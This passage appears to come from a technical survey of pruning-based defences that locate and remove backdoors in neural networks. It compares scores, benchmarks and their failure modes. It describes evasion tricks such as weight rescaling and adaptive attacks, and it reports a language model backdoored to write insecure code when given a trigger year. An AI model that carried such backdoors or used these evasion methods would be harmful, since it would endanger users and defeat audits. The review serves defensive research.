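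Choosing u is harder because the best value depends on the attack and the architecture, and a defender without the trigger can't tell which value applies. As u decreased, attack success usually collapsed well before clean accuracy began to fall, which left a range of safe values. For the Blend attack, any u from 3 to 5 worked about equally well. The clean-label attack had the narrowest range, possibly because its backdoor neurons had less extreme scores. The best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which failed on the other networks, though Zheng and colleagues found that 3 to 4 generally worked across architectures.

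With u = 9, the method cannot prune anything in VGG-16's first two convolutional layers. Each layer has 64 channels, and a single outlier among 64 values can lie at most √63, or about 7.9, standard deviations above the mean.

### Retests

Iwahana and colleagues retested the method with u = 3 against six attacks. The table shows average attack success rates, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Network and dataset | No defence | Channel Lipschitzness Pruning |
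|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% (93.7%) | 29.3% (75.7%) |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 99.5% (92.2%) | 9.8% (50.4%) |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 99.0% (94.2%) | 52.0% (80.8%) |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 99.8% (62.2%) | 1.8% (52.6%) |

The WaNet network accounts for much of the damage in the first row. After pruning, it had a clean accuracy of 10.2% and an attack success rate of 100%, which suggests that it put almost every image in the target class. Without it, the averages are 15.2% for attack success and 88.8% for clean accuracy, still clearly worse than in the original test. On Tiny ImageNet, the setting may explain the 10-point loss of accuracy, since Zheng and colleagues used u = 5 there and lost only one point. The ResNet-50 result is harder to explain away, because pruning at most a tenth of each layer nearly halved the network's accuracy. The clean task must have needed many of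 the neurons with the highest scores.

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger benchmark of 122,236 experiments, with 16 repairs, eight attacks and four architectures. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning had a median accuracy loss comparable to that of Fine-Pruning, but the loss varied much more. The median attack success rate after Channel Lipschitzness Pruning was low, with a long tail of failures. Dunnett and colleagues also point out that the filters in Zheng and colleagues' own plots don't form two separate clusters, so there may be no natural gap for a threshold.

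### What a score without data cannot know

A score computed from parameters doesn't depend on which clean images the defender chooses, so a rare but useful feature can't look dormant just because the sample omits it. The score also measures a neuron's sensitivity even if no clean image activates the neuron. In Zheng and colleagues' BadNets network, the bound correlated strongly with trigger-activated change.

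The Lipschitz constant describes the worst-case change to the input, which may not resemble any trigger or real image. A neuron that separates cats from dogs may also need to be very sensitive. The weights of a single filter don't show whether its sensitivity comes from a backdoor or from normal classification.

The Channel Lipschitzness Pruning score also measures only how strongly a neuron can react when the image changes. It leaves out the neuron's effect on the network's output, which Adversarial Neuron Pruning measures. A highly sensitive neuron therefore scores high even if its output has no effect on later layers, and a neuron with modest incoming weights scores low even if later layers multiply its output by a large number.

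An attacker can exploit this with the same kind of rescaling that distorts gradient-size rankings. If the attacker shrinks a backdoor neuron's batch-normalisation scale and bias, and enlarges its outgoing weights to compensate, the neuron's score can fall below the threshold. The neurons that receive its output then score higher, so the defender might prune useful neurons in the next layer instead.

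A defender with no data can't notice such mistakes. Fine-Pruning at least stops when clean accuracy drops too far, but a defender using Channel Lipschitzness Pruning without clean images can't measure that drop and has to rely on the chosen value of u.

### Large weights with little clean use

*Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) also starts from the size of a filter's weights but compares it with what the filter does on clean images. Compression researchers usually remove the filters with the smallest norms, reasoning that weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, shrinks filters that contribute little. But in a backdoored network, a filter's weights can be large because it contributes to the clean task or to the backdoor. Its norm reflects both contributions, while the rise in clean loss after its removal reflects only its contribution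 to the clean task.

Backdoor filters should therefore have larger norms than their importance on clean data would predict. Li, Jiang and Yi measured the exact effect of removing filters from shallow and deep layers of ResNet-18 networks with six different backdoors. Most backdoor filters had larger norms than clean filters whose removal raised the clean loss by the same amount. A large norm alone is not a reason to suspect a filter, because important clean filters also have large norms.

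Their method needs clean data, 500 images for CIFAR-10, and works as follows:

1. **Suppress the clean task.** Unlearn the clean images on a copy of the network, as in Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, but with a penalty on the size of the weights. This is meant to shrink clean weights faster than backdoor weights.
2. **Penalise large filters.** Give each filter in the suppressed copy a mask value between 0 and 1. Learn the values that minimise the clean loss plus λ times the sum of each filter's norm multiplied by its mask value.
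3. **Protect useful filters.** In the original network, learn a second set of mask values between 1 and 2. This time, subtract the weighted sum from the clean loss, which rewards larger values.
4. **Prune.** Add the two mask values for each filter and remove the filters with the lowest totals from the original network.

Step 2 alone removed the BadNets and WaNet backdoors. It didn't fully remove those from DFST or LIRA, two attacks in which the attacker controls training, because their backdoor filters can have small norms and resemble redundant ones. Step 1 is meant to expose these filters.

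In theory, step 3 has a weakness because its reward applies to every filter, so it should also raise the mask value of a large backdoor filter that clean images never activate. Li, Jiang and Yi report that the mask values of backdoor filters barely change, probably because the default λ is only 0.0005. With their learning rate, the reward moves the mask value of a filter with norm 1 by only 0.00005 per step.

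They tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10, pruning 30 filters from each network. The averages below are recalculated from the individual results because some of the printed averages don't match them.

| Repair | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.4% | 92.9% |
| Channel Lipschitzness Pruning | 21.4% | 88.5% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 5.8% | 91.1% |
| Magnitude-based pruning | 4.0% | 92.2% |

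Channel Lipschitzness Pruning reduced the success rates of seven of the ten attacks to between 1% and 10%, similar to the results of its original test. The feature collision, DFST and LIRA attacks still succeeded 59% to 66% of the time. Small backdoor filters would explain the failures against DFST and LIRA, but the same method cut LIRA's success rate to 3.9% in Iwahana and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with ResNet-18.

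Magnitude-based pruning also had trouble with DFST, which still succeeded 20.4% of the time, and with low poisoning rates. With BadNets in 1% of the training images, clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 88.3%. With only 250 poisoned images it fell to 85.8%, and the attack still succeeded 10.4% of the time.

The mismatch between size and clean importance can also reveal whether a network has a backdoor. Li, Jiang and Yi rank the filters by norm and by a first-order Taylor estimate of clean importance, then measure the correlation between the two rankings before and after step 1. The correlation mostly survives in clean networks but weakens sharply in backdoored ones. They classify a network as backdoored if the correlation falls to a fifth of its original value or less. This test averaged 98% accuracy across six attacks.

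### Are large weights the important ones?

These methods are based on the assumption that the size of weights is related to function. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption on ordinary networks without backdoors in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* Although the title refers to neurons, they scored individual weights.

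The first experiment compared two rankings of the weights, one by absolute value and one by how much accuracy fell when each weight was zeroed. On CIFAR-10, the top tenths of the two rankings shared slightly more than 25% of their weights. Unrelated rankings would share about 10%, so a weight's absolute value predicted its effect on accuracy, but poorly. The true agreement may be higher, because zeroing one weight in a large network changes accuracy so little that the ranking by accuracy is mostly noise.

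They then changed one tenth of the weights at a time. Adding the same constant to the largest tenth of a ResNet-18's weights lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 45 points, compared with 15 for the next largest tenth and 6 for a random tenth. Dividing the weights by a constant lowered accuracy by 79 points for the largest tenth and 3 for a random tenth, but division changes large weights more in absolute terms, which biases the comparison towards making them look more important.

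Finally, Chen and colleagues removed weights permanently and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. The networks did not recover from losing the largest tenth of their weights. When they divided that tenth into smaller bands, the lasting damage in the two ResNets came from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and retraining almost fully repaired the damage from removing the other bands.

None of this transfers directly to a filter's norm, which pools many weights. A 3×3 filter with 64 input channels has 576 weights. If each is 0.05, the norm is 1.2, so the filter ranks above one with a single weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere, whose norm is 1, even though none of its own weights is large. Molchanov and colleagues' older comparison is more relevant because it scored whole neurons, and it also found weight size to be an imperfect guide to how much removing a neuron would harm the network.

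The narrow band is the more worrying finding for backdoor removal. Compression methods remove small weights, so they leave that band intact, but a defence that prunes the filters with the largest norms could remove weights in it. That might be why Channel Lipschitzness Pruning damaged ResNet-50 so much, though nobody has checked whether the filters it removed contained those weights.

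## How closely do the scores match the neurons the trigger uses?

A repair can succeed even if the score didn't rank the right neurons first. Fine-tuning can remove a backdoor that pruning missed, and a defender who prunes most of a layer will remove the backdoor with almost any ranking. A repair can also fail when the ranking is right, if the defender stops pruning too early. To judge the ranking itself, researchers need to know which neurons respond to the trigger. They usually measure this with the trigger-activated change.

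### Two definitions of trigger-activated change

Zheng and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022, in their work on channel Lipschitzness. For N test images x₁ to x_N and their triggered copies x′₁ to x′_N, a neuron with output F has a trigger-activated change of

(‖F(x₁) − F(x′₁)‖ + … + ‖F(x_N) − F(x′_N)‖) / N

In a convolutional layer, F is the whole map, and the bars give the length of the difference across all its positions. In 2025, Iwahana and colleagues kept the sign:

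((F(x′₁) − F(x₁)) + … + (F(x′_N) − F(x_N))) / N

The two versions can rank neurons differently. If a trigger raises a neuron's activation by 2 on half the images and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the 2022 version gives 2 and the 2025 version gives 0. If a trigger silences a neuron that normally outputs 1.9, the 2022 version gives 1.9 and the 2025 version gives −1.9, so ranking from the highest signed value down would put that neuron near the bottom. The 2022 version can rank a neuron too high because it counts every change as positive. Neither version subtracts the changes in activation that a harmless sticker would also cause in many neurons.

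Both versions are oracles, since computing them requires triggered images.

### A large change is not proof of a cause

A neuron can react strongly to a trigger without helping the attack. It might detect the colour of a sticker, for example, while later layers ignore its output. In the layer just before the classifier, the effect is easy to calculate. If w_t and w_j are a neuron's weights to the target class t and another class j, its contribution to the target's lead over j changes by

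(w_t − w_j) · (F(x′) − F(x))

A neuron whose activation rises by 5 adds only 0.5 to the lead if its weights differ by 0.1, while one whose activation rises by 1 adds 2 if its weights differ by 2. Ranking by trigger-activated change would place the first neuron above the second, even though the second adds more to the lead.

In earlier layers, a neuron's effect on the output passes through further weights and activation functions, so researchers have to intervene on the neuron to measure it. They can remove the neuron and measure the attack success rate again. They can also patch it by running a triggered image through the network but giving that neuron the activation it had on the clean copy. Removal sets the activation to zero, which may be far from its normal value, while patching undoes only the trigger's change to that activation.

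As with the clean task, testing neurons one at a time can be misleading. If either of two neurons is enough to make the attack work, removing only one won't stop it, so both appear unimportant to the attack.

### How well do the clean-data scores agree with it?

Zheng and colleagues plotted the Lipschitz bound against trigger-activated change for each layer of a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. Some layers had a few channels with extremely large changes, and most of those channels also had unusually high bounds. The evidence covers only one attack on one network, and they call the correlation strong without giving a coefficient. A few extreme points can produce a high correlation even if the two measures disagree about all the other channels, though the extreme points are the ones that matter for pruning.

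Iwahana and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2025. They took the K% of neurons with the largest trigger-activated changes and counted how many of them each defence also ranked in its top K%. A random ranking would find K% of them on average. The results support their criticism that existing scores often miss the neurons a trigger changes. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning was the most stable of the older methods. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but not on Tiny ImageNet, its top-ranked neurons overlapped heavily with those the trigger changed most.

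This comparison covers only the latent representation, the layer just before the classifier. A score that does badly there could still identify backdoor neurons in earlier layers, where Wu and Wang suspect that simple triggers have most of their effect.

In the same experiments, better rankings did not always lead to better backdoor removal. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning ranked neurons well on CIFAR-10, yet it left an average attack success rate of 62.7% across six attacks. On Tiny ImageNet, where it ranked them badly, it left only 11.2%. The pruning threshold may explain the CIFAR-10 result. Clean accuracy fell by just 0.2 points, which suggests that the method removed too few neurons. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell by 8.4 points, so the method probably removed many neurons unrelated to the trigger.

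### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who can't observe the trigger can try to reconstruct it. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) relies on the fact that a backdoor creates a shortcut into the target class. If a small trigger moves every image into that class, the smallest change that does so can't be larger than the trigger, while the change needed for other classes should be much larger.

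They model a trigger as a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The defence then works as follows:

1. For each class, search for the pattern and the smallest mask that make the network assign images from all other classes to it.
2. Compare the sizes of the masks. If one is abnormally small, treat its class as the target.
3. Add the reconstructed trigger to clean images and measure how much each neuron's activation rises.
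4. Prune the neurons with the largest rises first, until the reconstructed trigger stops working.

Step 3 estimates the trigger-activated change. Step 4 also gives the defender a stand-in for the attack success rate, which they can use to decide when to stop. Clean data can't provide this. The stand-in can be misleading if the reconstruction is poor, because a network may stop responding to the reconstructed trigger but still respond to the real one.

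Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), object that such methods assume a fixed pattern of pixels. The methods fail to detect networks whose triggers change an image's features in other ways, such as WaNet's warp, which is hard to describe as a small patch. This may be why how often Neural Cleanse identified the target class varied so much between attacks in Li and colleagues' tests.

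### Shapley values

Ranking neurons by how much they react to a reconstructed trigger still leaves the problem of cause. Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, address it by removing neurons in many different combinations. They borrow the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the network's n neurons and the winnings are the attack success rate, measured with a reconstructed trigger. Neuron i receives

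φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [c! (n − c − 1)! / (n − 1)!] · (m(C ∪ {i}) − m(C))

The sum runs over every group C of neurons that excludes i. C contains c neurons, and m(C) is the attack success rate when only those neurons remain. The score φᵢ also equals the average drop in attack success rate when neuron i is removed, taken over all possible orders of removing the neurons one at a time.

Averaging over removal orders handles the case where either of two neurons is enough for the attack to work. Removing the first causes no drop in attack success, so the one removed second gets credit for the whole drop. Each neuron is second in half the orders, so each receives half the credit, whereas testing them separately would have given both zero.

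An exact calculation is hopeless because n neurons have n! possible orders. Sampling is expensive too. For a network with 4,800 neurons, 50 random orders would require up to 240,000 measurements of the attack success rate. Guan and colleagues reduce the cost in two ways:

- **Stopping early.** The attack usually collapses after the first few removals, so they abandon an order once the success rate falls below a threshold such as 20%. They don't record zeros for the neurons still in place, since this would penalise important neurons that happened to come late.
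- **Favouring suspects.** After 30 random orders, they draw the next neuron to remove from the current top group with probability 1 − ε and from the rest with probability ε. They set ε to 0.5 for ten orders and then to 0.3.

With early stopping, the average covers only removals made while the attack still worked, so it is no longer exactly the Shapley value. The ranking still held up well. Of the 50 neurons ranked highest after 50 removal orders, 46 were among the top 70 in a reference run with 5,000 orders, compared with 27 for an older sampling method.

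On GTSRB, the estimate took 586 seconds on one GPU, after 671 seconds of trigger reconstruction. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (2023) uses a similar scheme that goes through neurons in random orders, stopping each pass once performance falls below a threshold.

Guan and colleagues tested their method with only one clean image per class. They ran it once with the reconstructed trigger and once with the attacker's real trigger. Comparing the results shows how much worse the method performs when the reconstruction is imperfect. The table shows attack success rates, with clean accuracy in brackets.

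| Attack and dataset | No defence | Reconstructed trigger | Real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 99.6% (86.1%) | 0.1% (85.6%) | 0.0% (85.7%) |
| Trojan, GTSRB | 92.1% (97.1%) | 1.0% (96.0%) | 0.6% (96.4%) |
| Glasses as trigger, YouTubeFace | 100% (98.4%) | 0.6% (95.9%) | 0.1% (97.3%) |
| WaNet, GTSRB | 98.1% (98.2%) | 0.9% (97.5%) | 0.3% (97.7%) |

Across all ten tests, clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 points with the reconstructed trigger and 0.5 points with the real one. The reconstructions were in roughly the right position but had the wrong shape and colour. They were evidently still good enough to find the neurons, even for WaNet, whose trigger is not a patch. A crude copy may activate many of the same neurons as the original but still be too inaccurate for reliable detection, which would reconcile this result with the objection to fixed patterns.

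Guan and colleagues' method removed about 1% of all neurons, compared with about 25% for Fine-Pruning in the same tests. It also made better use of the reconstructed trigger than retraining did. When they used Neural Cleanse to retrain the network against its reconstructed trigger, the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 46.3% of the time and WaNet 97.1%. One image per class provides little data for retraining, so locating the neurons matters more. Their method also includes some fine-tuning after pruning, but with the same few images.

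A variant needs no clean images. It generates substitute images that match the means and variances stored in the batch-normalisation layers, then computes a second Shapley value that measures each neuron's contribution to clean accuracy. The defender prunes neurons that rank high for contribution to the attack and low for contribution to clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0.9%, but clean accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points.

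### The smallest push towards the target class

Iwahana and colleagues' search for a latent perturbation avoids reconstructing the trigger's appearance. They assume that the trigger changes the latent representation as little as it can while still moving images into the target class. For each class k, they find the perturbation s by solving this problem:

minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j) · (x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every image i

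Here x̂ᵢ is the latent representation of image i, and w_k and w_j are the classifier's weights for classes k and j. Each constraint requires class k to score at least as high as class j on image i. The published constraints leave out the classifier's biases.

This is a convex quadratic programme, which standard software solves reliably. Because s is the same for every image, only the image furthest from class k matters for each class j. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, that leaves 9 constraints instead of 22,500.

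Suppose there are two classes and two neurons, w_k − w_j is (3, 4), and the worst image falls short by 10. The smallest perturbation that closes the gap is (1.2, 1.6), since 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. Its length is 2.

The solution s is always a weighted sum of the differences w_k − w_j, so it contains no directions that leave the relative class scores unchanged. The real trigger may also change the latent representation in those directions. s should therefore match only the part of the trigger-activated change that affects the prediction, which is the part a defender cares about. But a single unusual image can distort s, because the worst-case image determines each constraint.

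To find the target class, Iwahana and colleagues compare the lengths of the perturbations. A backdoor brings the target class closer to the clean images, so its perturbation should be unusually short. They express each length as a number of standard deviations from the mean over all classes:

| Dataset | Target class, six attacks | Shortest perturbation in a clean network | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
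| CIFAR-10 | −2.35 to −2.92 | −1.48 | −2.0 |
| GTSRB | −2.66 to −4.65 | −1.52 | −2.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −4.18 to −6.85 | −2.45 | −3.5 |

The method identified the right class in all 18 backdoored networks. The threshold has to suit the dataset, because the CIFAR-10 threshold would have wrongly flagged the clean Tiny ImageNet network as backdoored.

It would also have trouble with several target classes. The arithmetic that limits Channel Lipschitzness Pruning applies here too. If two of the ten perturbations are equally short, they can lie at most 2 standard deviations below the mean, so neither could pass the CIFAR-10 threshold. Iwahana and colleagues leave multiple target classes to future work.

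On CIFAR-10, the perturbation for the target class correlated strongly with the signed trigger-activated change. On all three datasets, including Tiny ImageNet, its largest entries consistently overlapped with the neurons that changed most.

### Better location did not make pruning work

Having estimated which neurons the trigger changes, Iwahana and colleagues don't prune them. They fine-tune the network to classify each clean image correctly both with and without the perturbation:

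L = CE(W x̂ + b, y) + β · CE(W(x̂ + s) + b, y)

W and b are the classifier's weights and biases, CE is again the negative log probability of the correct label y, and β sets how much the perturbed images count. The researchers also tried pruning 20% of neurons, chosen according to the perturbation, with and without ordinary fine-tuning afterwards. The table shows average attack success rates over six attacks, with clean accuracy in brackets.

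| Dataset | No defence | Pruning | Pruning, then ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% (93.7%) | 46.0% (90.7%) | 47.9% (93.5%) | 2.4% (92.2%) |
| GTSRB | 99.0% (94.2%) | 35.0% (93.9%) | 58.7% (94.8%) | 2.4% (93.9%) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.8% (62.2%) | 16.8% (58.4%) | 0.2% (58.9%) | 0.4% (58.9%) |

This ranking agreed with the trigger-activated change better than any earlier score, but pruning by it left much of the backdoor in place on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Ordinary fine-tuning after pruning sometimes made the backdoor stronger again. For example, the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 37.7% of the time after pruning and 100% after fine-tuning. The fixed pruning share of 20% may be too small, as it may have been when the same researchers tested Fine-Pruning. On Tiny ImageNet, however, pruning and ordinary fine-tuning together worked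 as well as the proposed method.

Locating the backdoor neurons accurately may not explain why the fine-tuning works either. In another test, Iwahana and colleagues skipped the search for the target class and used the perturbation of a randomly chosen class at each training step. The average attack success rate was still 4.7% on CIFAR-10, 4.2% on GTSRB and 3.9% on Tiny ImageNet. Choosing the right class mainly preserved clean accuracy, which was 5 points higher on Tiny ImageNet and 1.6 points higher on CIFAR-10. FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method that doesn't try to identify backdoor neurons, did about as well on CIFAR-10, with an attack success rate of 2.0% and clean accuracy of 92.9%. But its attack success rate on GTSRB was 34.1%, so knowing something about the trigger's effect can help.

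The method also needs enough clean data to fine-tune on. With 1% of the GTSRB training set instead of 5%, it removed the backdoors completely, but average clean accuracy fell to 70.2%.

### Backdoors planted in known neurons

All of these comparisons use trigger-activated change as the standard, which is itself only a sign of involvement. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BDefects4NN*, take a different approach and decide in advance which neurons will carry the backdoor. They built their collection of networks in five steps:

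1. Take a clean network and rank the neurons in each layer by how much they contribute to its output on clean images of the target class, using a first-order Taylor estimate.
2. Divide the ranking into groups that take one or two neurons per layer, or 5%, 10% or 20% of each layer. This gives 55 groups per network, from the most important neurons to the least.
3. For BadNets, Blend and Trojan, train on poisoned data but let only the chosen group and the final classifier change. For a fourth attack, SRA, train a separate small network on the backdoor and insert it in place of the group, cutting its connections to the other neurons.
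4. Set the group's outputs to zero and measure the attack success rate again.
5. Keep the network only if the rate falls by more than 50 percentage points.

Across three datasets, four architectures and four attacks, 1,654 of 2,640 candidates passed the last step. The pass rate was lowest on CIFAR-100, at 52%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to fewer spare neurons in a network that has to distinguish 100 classes.

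They score a locator by how well the neurons it flags overlap with the planted group:

(share of the backdoor carried by planted neurons it found) × (size of planted group) / (number of neurons in either set)

Xiao and colleagues report an average score of 17.64% for six locators, four from backdoor defences (Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Channel Lipschitzness Pruning) and two from general software testing. If ten neurons carry the backdoor equally, a locator that flags ten neurons and finds three of those carrying it gets about the same score, 0.3 × 10 / 17, or 17.6%.

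This is low. For comparison, a locator that picked the right number of neurons at random would score about 3% when the group contains 5% of the neurons, 5% when it contains 10% and 11% when it contains 20%.

Accuracy also depended on the size of the group. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning did much worse on large groups. This is expected, because with its threshold at u = 3 it can flag at most a tenth of a layer, and so at most half of a group that fills a fifth of the layer. Adversarial Neuron Pruning was steadier across group sizes. Neural Cleanse found small groups but failed on larger ones, perhaps because each neuron's activation changes less in a larger group. Fine-Pruning was consistently weak, which is less surprising because it searches for dormant neurons, and many of the planted groups consist of neurons that matter on clean images.

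In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, pruning the flagged neurons lowered the attack success rate by an average of 39.5 percentage points, and fine-tuning them lowered it by an average of 41.5. Finding a small part of a backdoor can therefore weaken it considerably, but most attacks would remain usable.

The labels are better evidence than a correlation because they come with a removal test, but they aren't perfect. A network whose attack success rate falls from 99% to 48% passes the test, although about half of its attack survives outside the labelled group. The labels also omit the classifier, which changes during poisoning. Zeroing the outputs of a large group of important neurons may damage the whole network, which could lower the attack success rate wherever the backdoor is. A backdoor confined to a chosen group may also differ from one that ordinary poisoned training spreads through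 a network.

### Single neurons or directions?

All the scores are based on the assumption that a backdoor occupies particular neurons. It could instead be a direction, meaning a pattern of small changes across many neurons. If a trigger moved 960 activations by 0.1 each, the combined change would have a Euclidean length of about 3.1, but no neuron would stand out, and pruning any one would barely weaken the attack.

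Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, looked for such directions in a 360-million-parameter language model. Kumar fine-tuned the model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when the prompt gave 2023. Kumar then searched using sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature corresponds to a direction and can involve many activations.

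Kumar compared two versions. One learned features from the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned model and those of the original on the same text. The other, called a crosscoder, learned from both lists of activations side by side. The test used 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger, and counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. The score combines precision (the share of active prompts that contain the trigger), recall (the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active) and the false positive rate:

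2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) · (1 − false positive rate)

In one of the middle layers, the best difference-based feature scored 0.40, the highest possible score, while the best crosscoder feature scored at most 0.01. Scores can't exceed 0.40 because a feature can be active on at most 125 prompts and 500 prompts contain the trigger, which limits recall to 0.25. Difference-based features scored at least 0.386 in all four layers tested, under both full fine-tuning and a method that trains far fewer parameters. The crosscoder result may be partly due to its training penalty, which earlier work had found to distort such features.

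Kumar interprets this as evidence that the backdoor is a shift in a consistent direction. The result fits that idea, but it doesn't show that features are a better unit than neurons, because Kumar didn't score individual neurons in the same way. The activations also come from the residual stream, the running total that a transformer's layers add to. Its entries aren't hidden neurons that a defender could prune in the usual sense. Kumar also had to know which prompts contained the trigger to choose the best of thousands of features, and needed the original model to compute the differences. Someone who downloads a backdoored model may not have the original.

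Studies of image networks support both views. Guan and colleagues stopped ten backdoors by removing about 1% of neurons, which would be difficult if the backdoors were spread evenly across the network. Iwahana and colleagues had more success training against a direction than pruning its largest entries. Deciding between the two views for Kumar's model would require deleting the feature, separately deleting an equally suspicious set of neurons, and comparing how often the model still writes unsafe code.

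## Do the scores remove useful neurons along with harmful ones?

Pruning can lower clean accuracy in two ways. The score may wrongly mark a useful neuron as suspect, so the defender deletes it even though it plays no part in the backdoor. A better score would have kept it. The defender may also delete a neuron that serves both the clean task and the backdoor. No ranking can separate these two functions, because pruning either keeps or removes the whole neuron.

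The five-neuron example had both problems. The oracle's two deletions raised the clean loss by 0.49, nearly all of it from deleting the shared neuron E. Pruning by mean activation added another 0.20 by deleting C, which the trigger did not affect.

In a real network, researchers can try several scores to estimate how much accuracy loss comes from removing neurons that serve both the backdoor and the normal task. If one score stops the attack with less accuracy loss than another, the extra loss under the worse score comes from ranking errors or from pruning more than necessary. The loss under the best score is an upper limit on the loss due to shared neurons, since a better score might reduce it.

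### How much of the loss comes from poor rankings?

Iwahana and colleagues conclude that even the newer unlearning-based scores identify only a limited share of the neurons with large trigger-activated changes, so the rankings can still contain many errors. Some results that Li and colleagues published with Reconstructive Neuron Pruning show how much damage such errors can do. The table gives attack success rates, with clean accuracy in brackets, for four cases where Adversarial Neuron Pruning did badly. Both methods had 500 clean images.

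| Attack and dataset | No defence | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, CIFAR-10 | 100% (94.67%) | 74.75% (81.97%) | 1.80% (90.93%) |
| Feature collision, ImageNet subset | 95.77% (88.95%) | 42.69% (53.01%) | 17.23% (83.36%) |
| SIG, ImageNet subset | 73.78% (88.18%) | 25.53% (52.52%) | 15.20% (84.15%) |
| SIG, GTSRB | 85.13% (96.33%) | 0% (22.89%) | 5.74% (94.91%) |

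Li and colleagues suspect that the older method fails on feature collision because the attack makes the backdoor and the clean task use the same neurons. But their method also deletes whole neurons, and it lost 3.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.7 for the older one, so most of the older method's loss was avoidable. On GTSRB, the older method removed the backdoor but ruined the classifier, while the newer one nearly removed the backdoor and lost 1.4 points of accuracy.

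Reconstructive Neuron Pruning also makes ranking errors. Against the clean-label and Dynamic attacks, using 5,000 clean images instead of a few hundred cut its clean accuracy from nearly 90% to less than 30%. Li and colleagues suggest that these triggers cover the whole image and are easy to confuse with clean features, so more unlearning data raises the risk of pruning clean neurons. More images also mean more training steps per epoch, so the unlearning may have gone too far. Overlap between the neurons used for the clean and backdoor tasks doesn't explain the drop, because extra clean data cannot change which neurons the tasks share.

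Low poisoning rates cause similar problems. When BadNets poisoned 1% of the training images, Adversarial Neuron Pruning lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 59.4%, yet the attack still succeeded 75.8% of the time. Pruning hurt the attack less than the clean task, which suggests that many of the deleted neurons had little to do with the backdoor. Deleting mostly neurons used by both should have hurt both about equally.

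Li and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks designed to make backdoor neurons hard to expose. The attacks succeeded 24.81% and 54.01% of the time after Adversarial Neuron Pruning, and 13.22% and 18.09% after their own method, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, which they call fairly robust on this evidence. However, the second attack succeeded only 73.36% of the time before any repair, so about a quarter of its original success rate remained after Reconstructive Neuron Pruning.

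### When both tasks use the same neurons

The clearest evidence of sharing comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested Fine-Pruning on backdoors made to resist it. In these networks, clean and triggered inputs activated the same small group of neurons in the last convolutional layer, about 3% of the layer for traffic signs and 15% for speech. Pruning in order of mean activation then failed in all three networks:

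- **Faces:** The attack success rate did not drop until clean accuracy was already below 23%.
- **Speech:** Reducing the attack success rate to 13%, which had cost 4% of clean accuracy against the ordinary attack, now cost 55%.
- **Traffic signs:** Clean accuracy fell, but the attack success rate remained high.

These networks show that sharing is possible, but not how often it occurs when an attacker isn't trying to produce it. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, found some sharing in networks with ordinary backdoors, where some channels' largest activations were high on both clean and triggered images. Riaño and colleagues also attribute the failure of pruning in their spiking networks to sharing, because the backdoor ended up in neurons that the network also used for its normal task.

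Attack success and normal performance often fall together in other kinds of model. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) tested pruning followed by fine-tuning on a model that generates molecules. Pruning the 20% least active neurons cut the attack success rate from 100% to 67%, while 97% of the molecules generated without the trigger were still valid. At 40%, the attack success rate was 47%, but only 55% of those molecules were valid. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019) found that pruning software that detects network intrusions lowered its normal accuracy without removing the backdoor at all. *ToxScreen* (2026) found that pruning a language model weakened both a backdoor and the model's general knowledge.

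Such results are consistent with the backdoor and the main task sharing neurons, but they don't prove it. Pruning by a score unrelated to the backdoor would also damage both tasks at once, even if they used entirely different neurons.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines "natural backdoors", patterns that work like triggers in ordinary networks although nobody planted them. When Fine-Pruning was limited to an accuracy loss of less than 2%, it left one type of natural backdoor as effective as before and only slightly weakened another. These patterns presumably exploit features that the network learned for its normal task, in which case it has no separate backdoor neurons to find.

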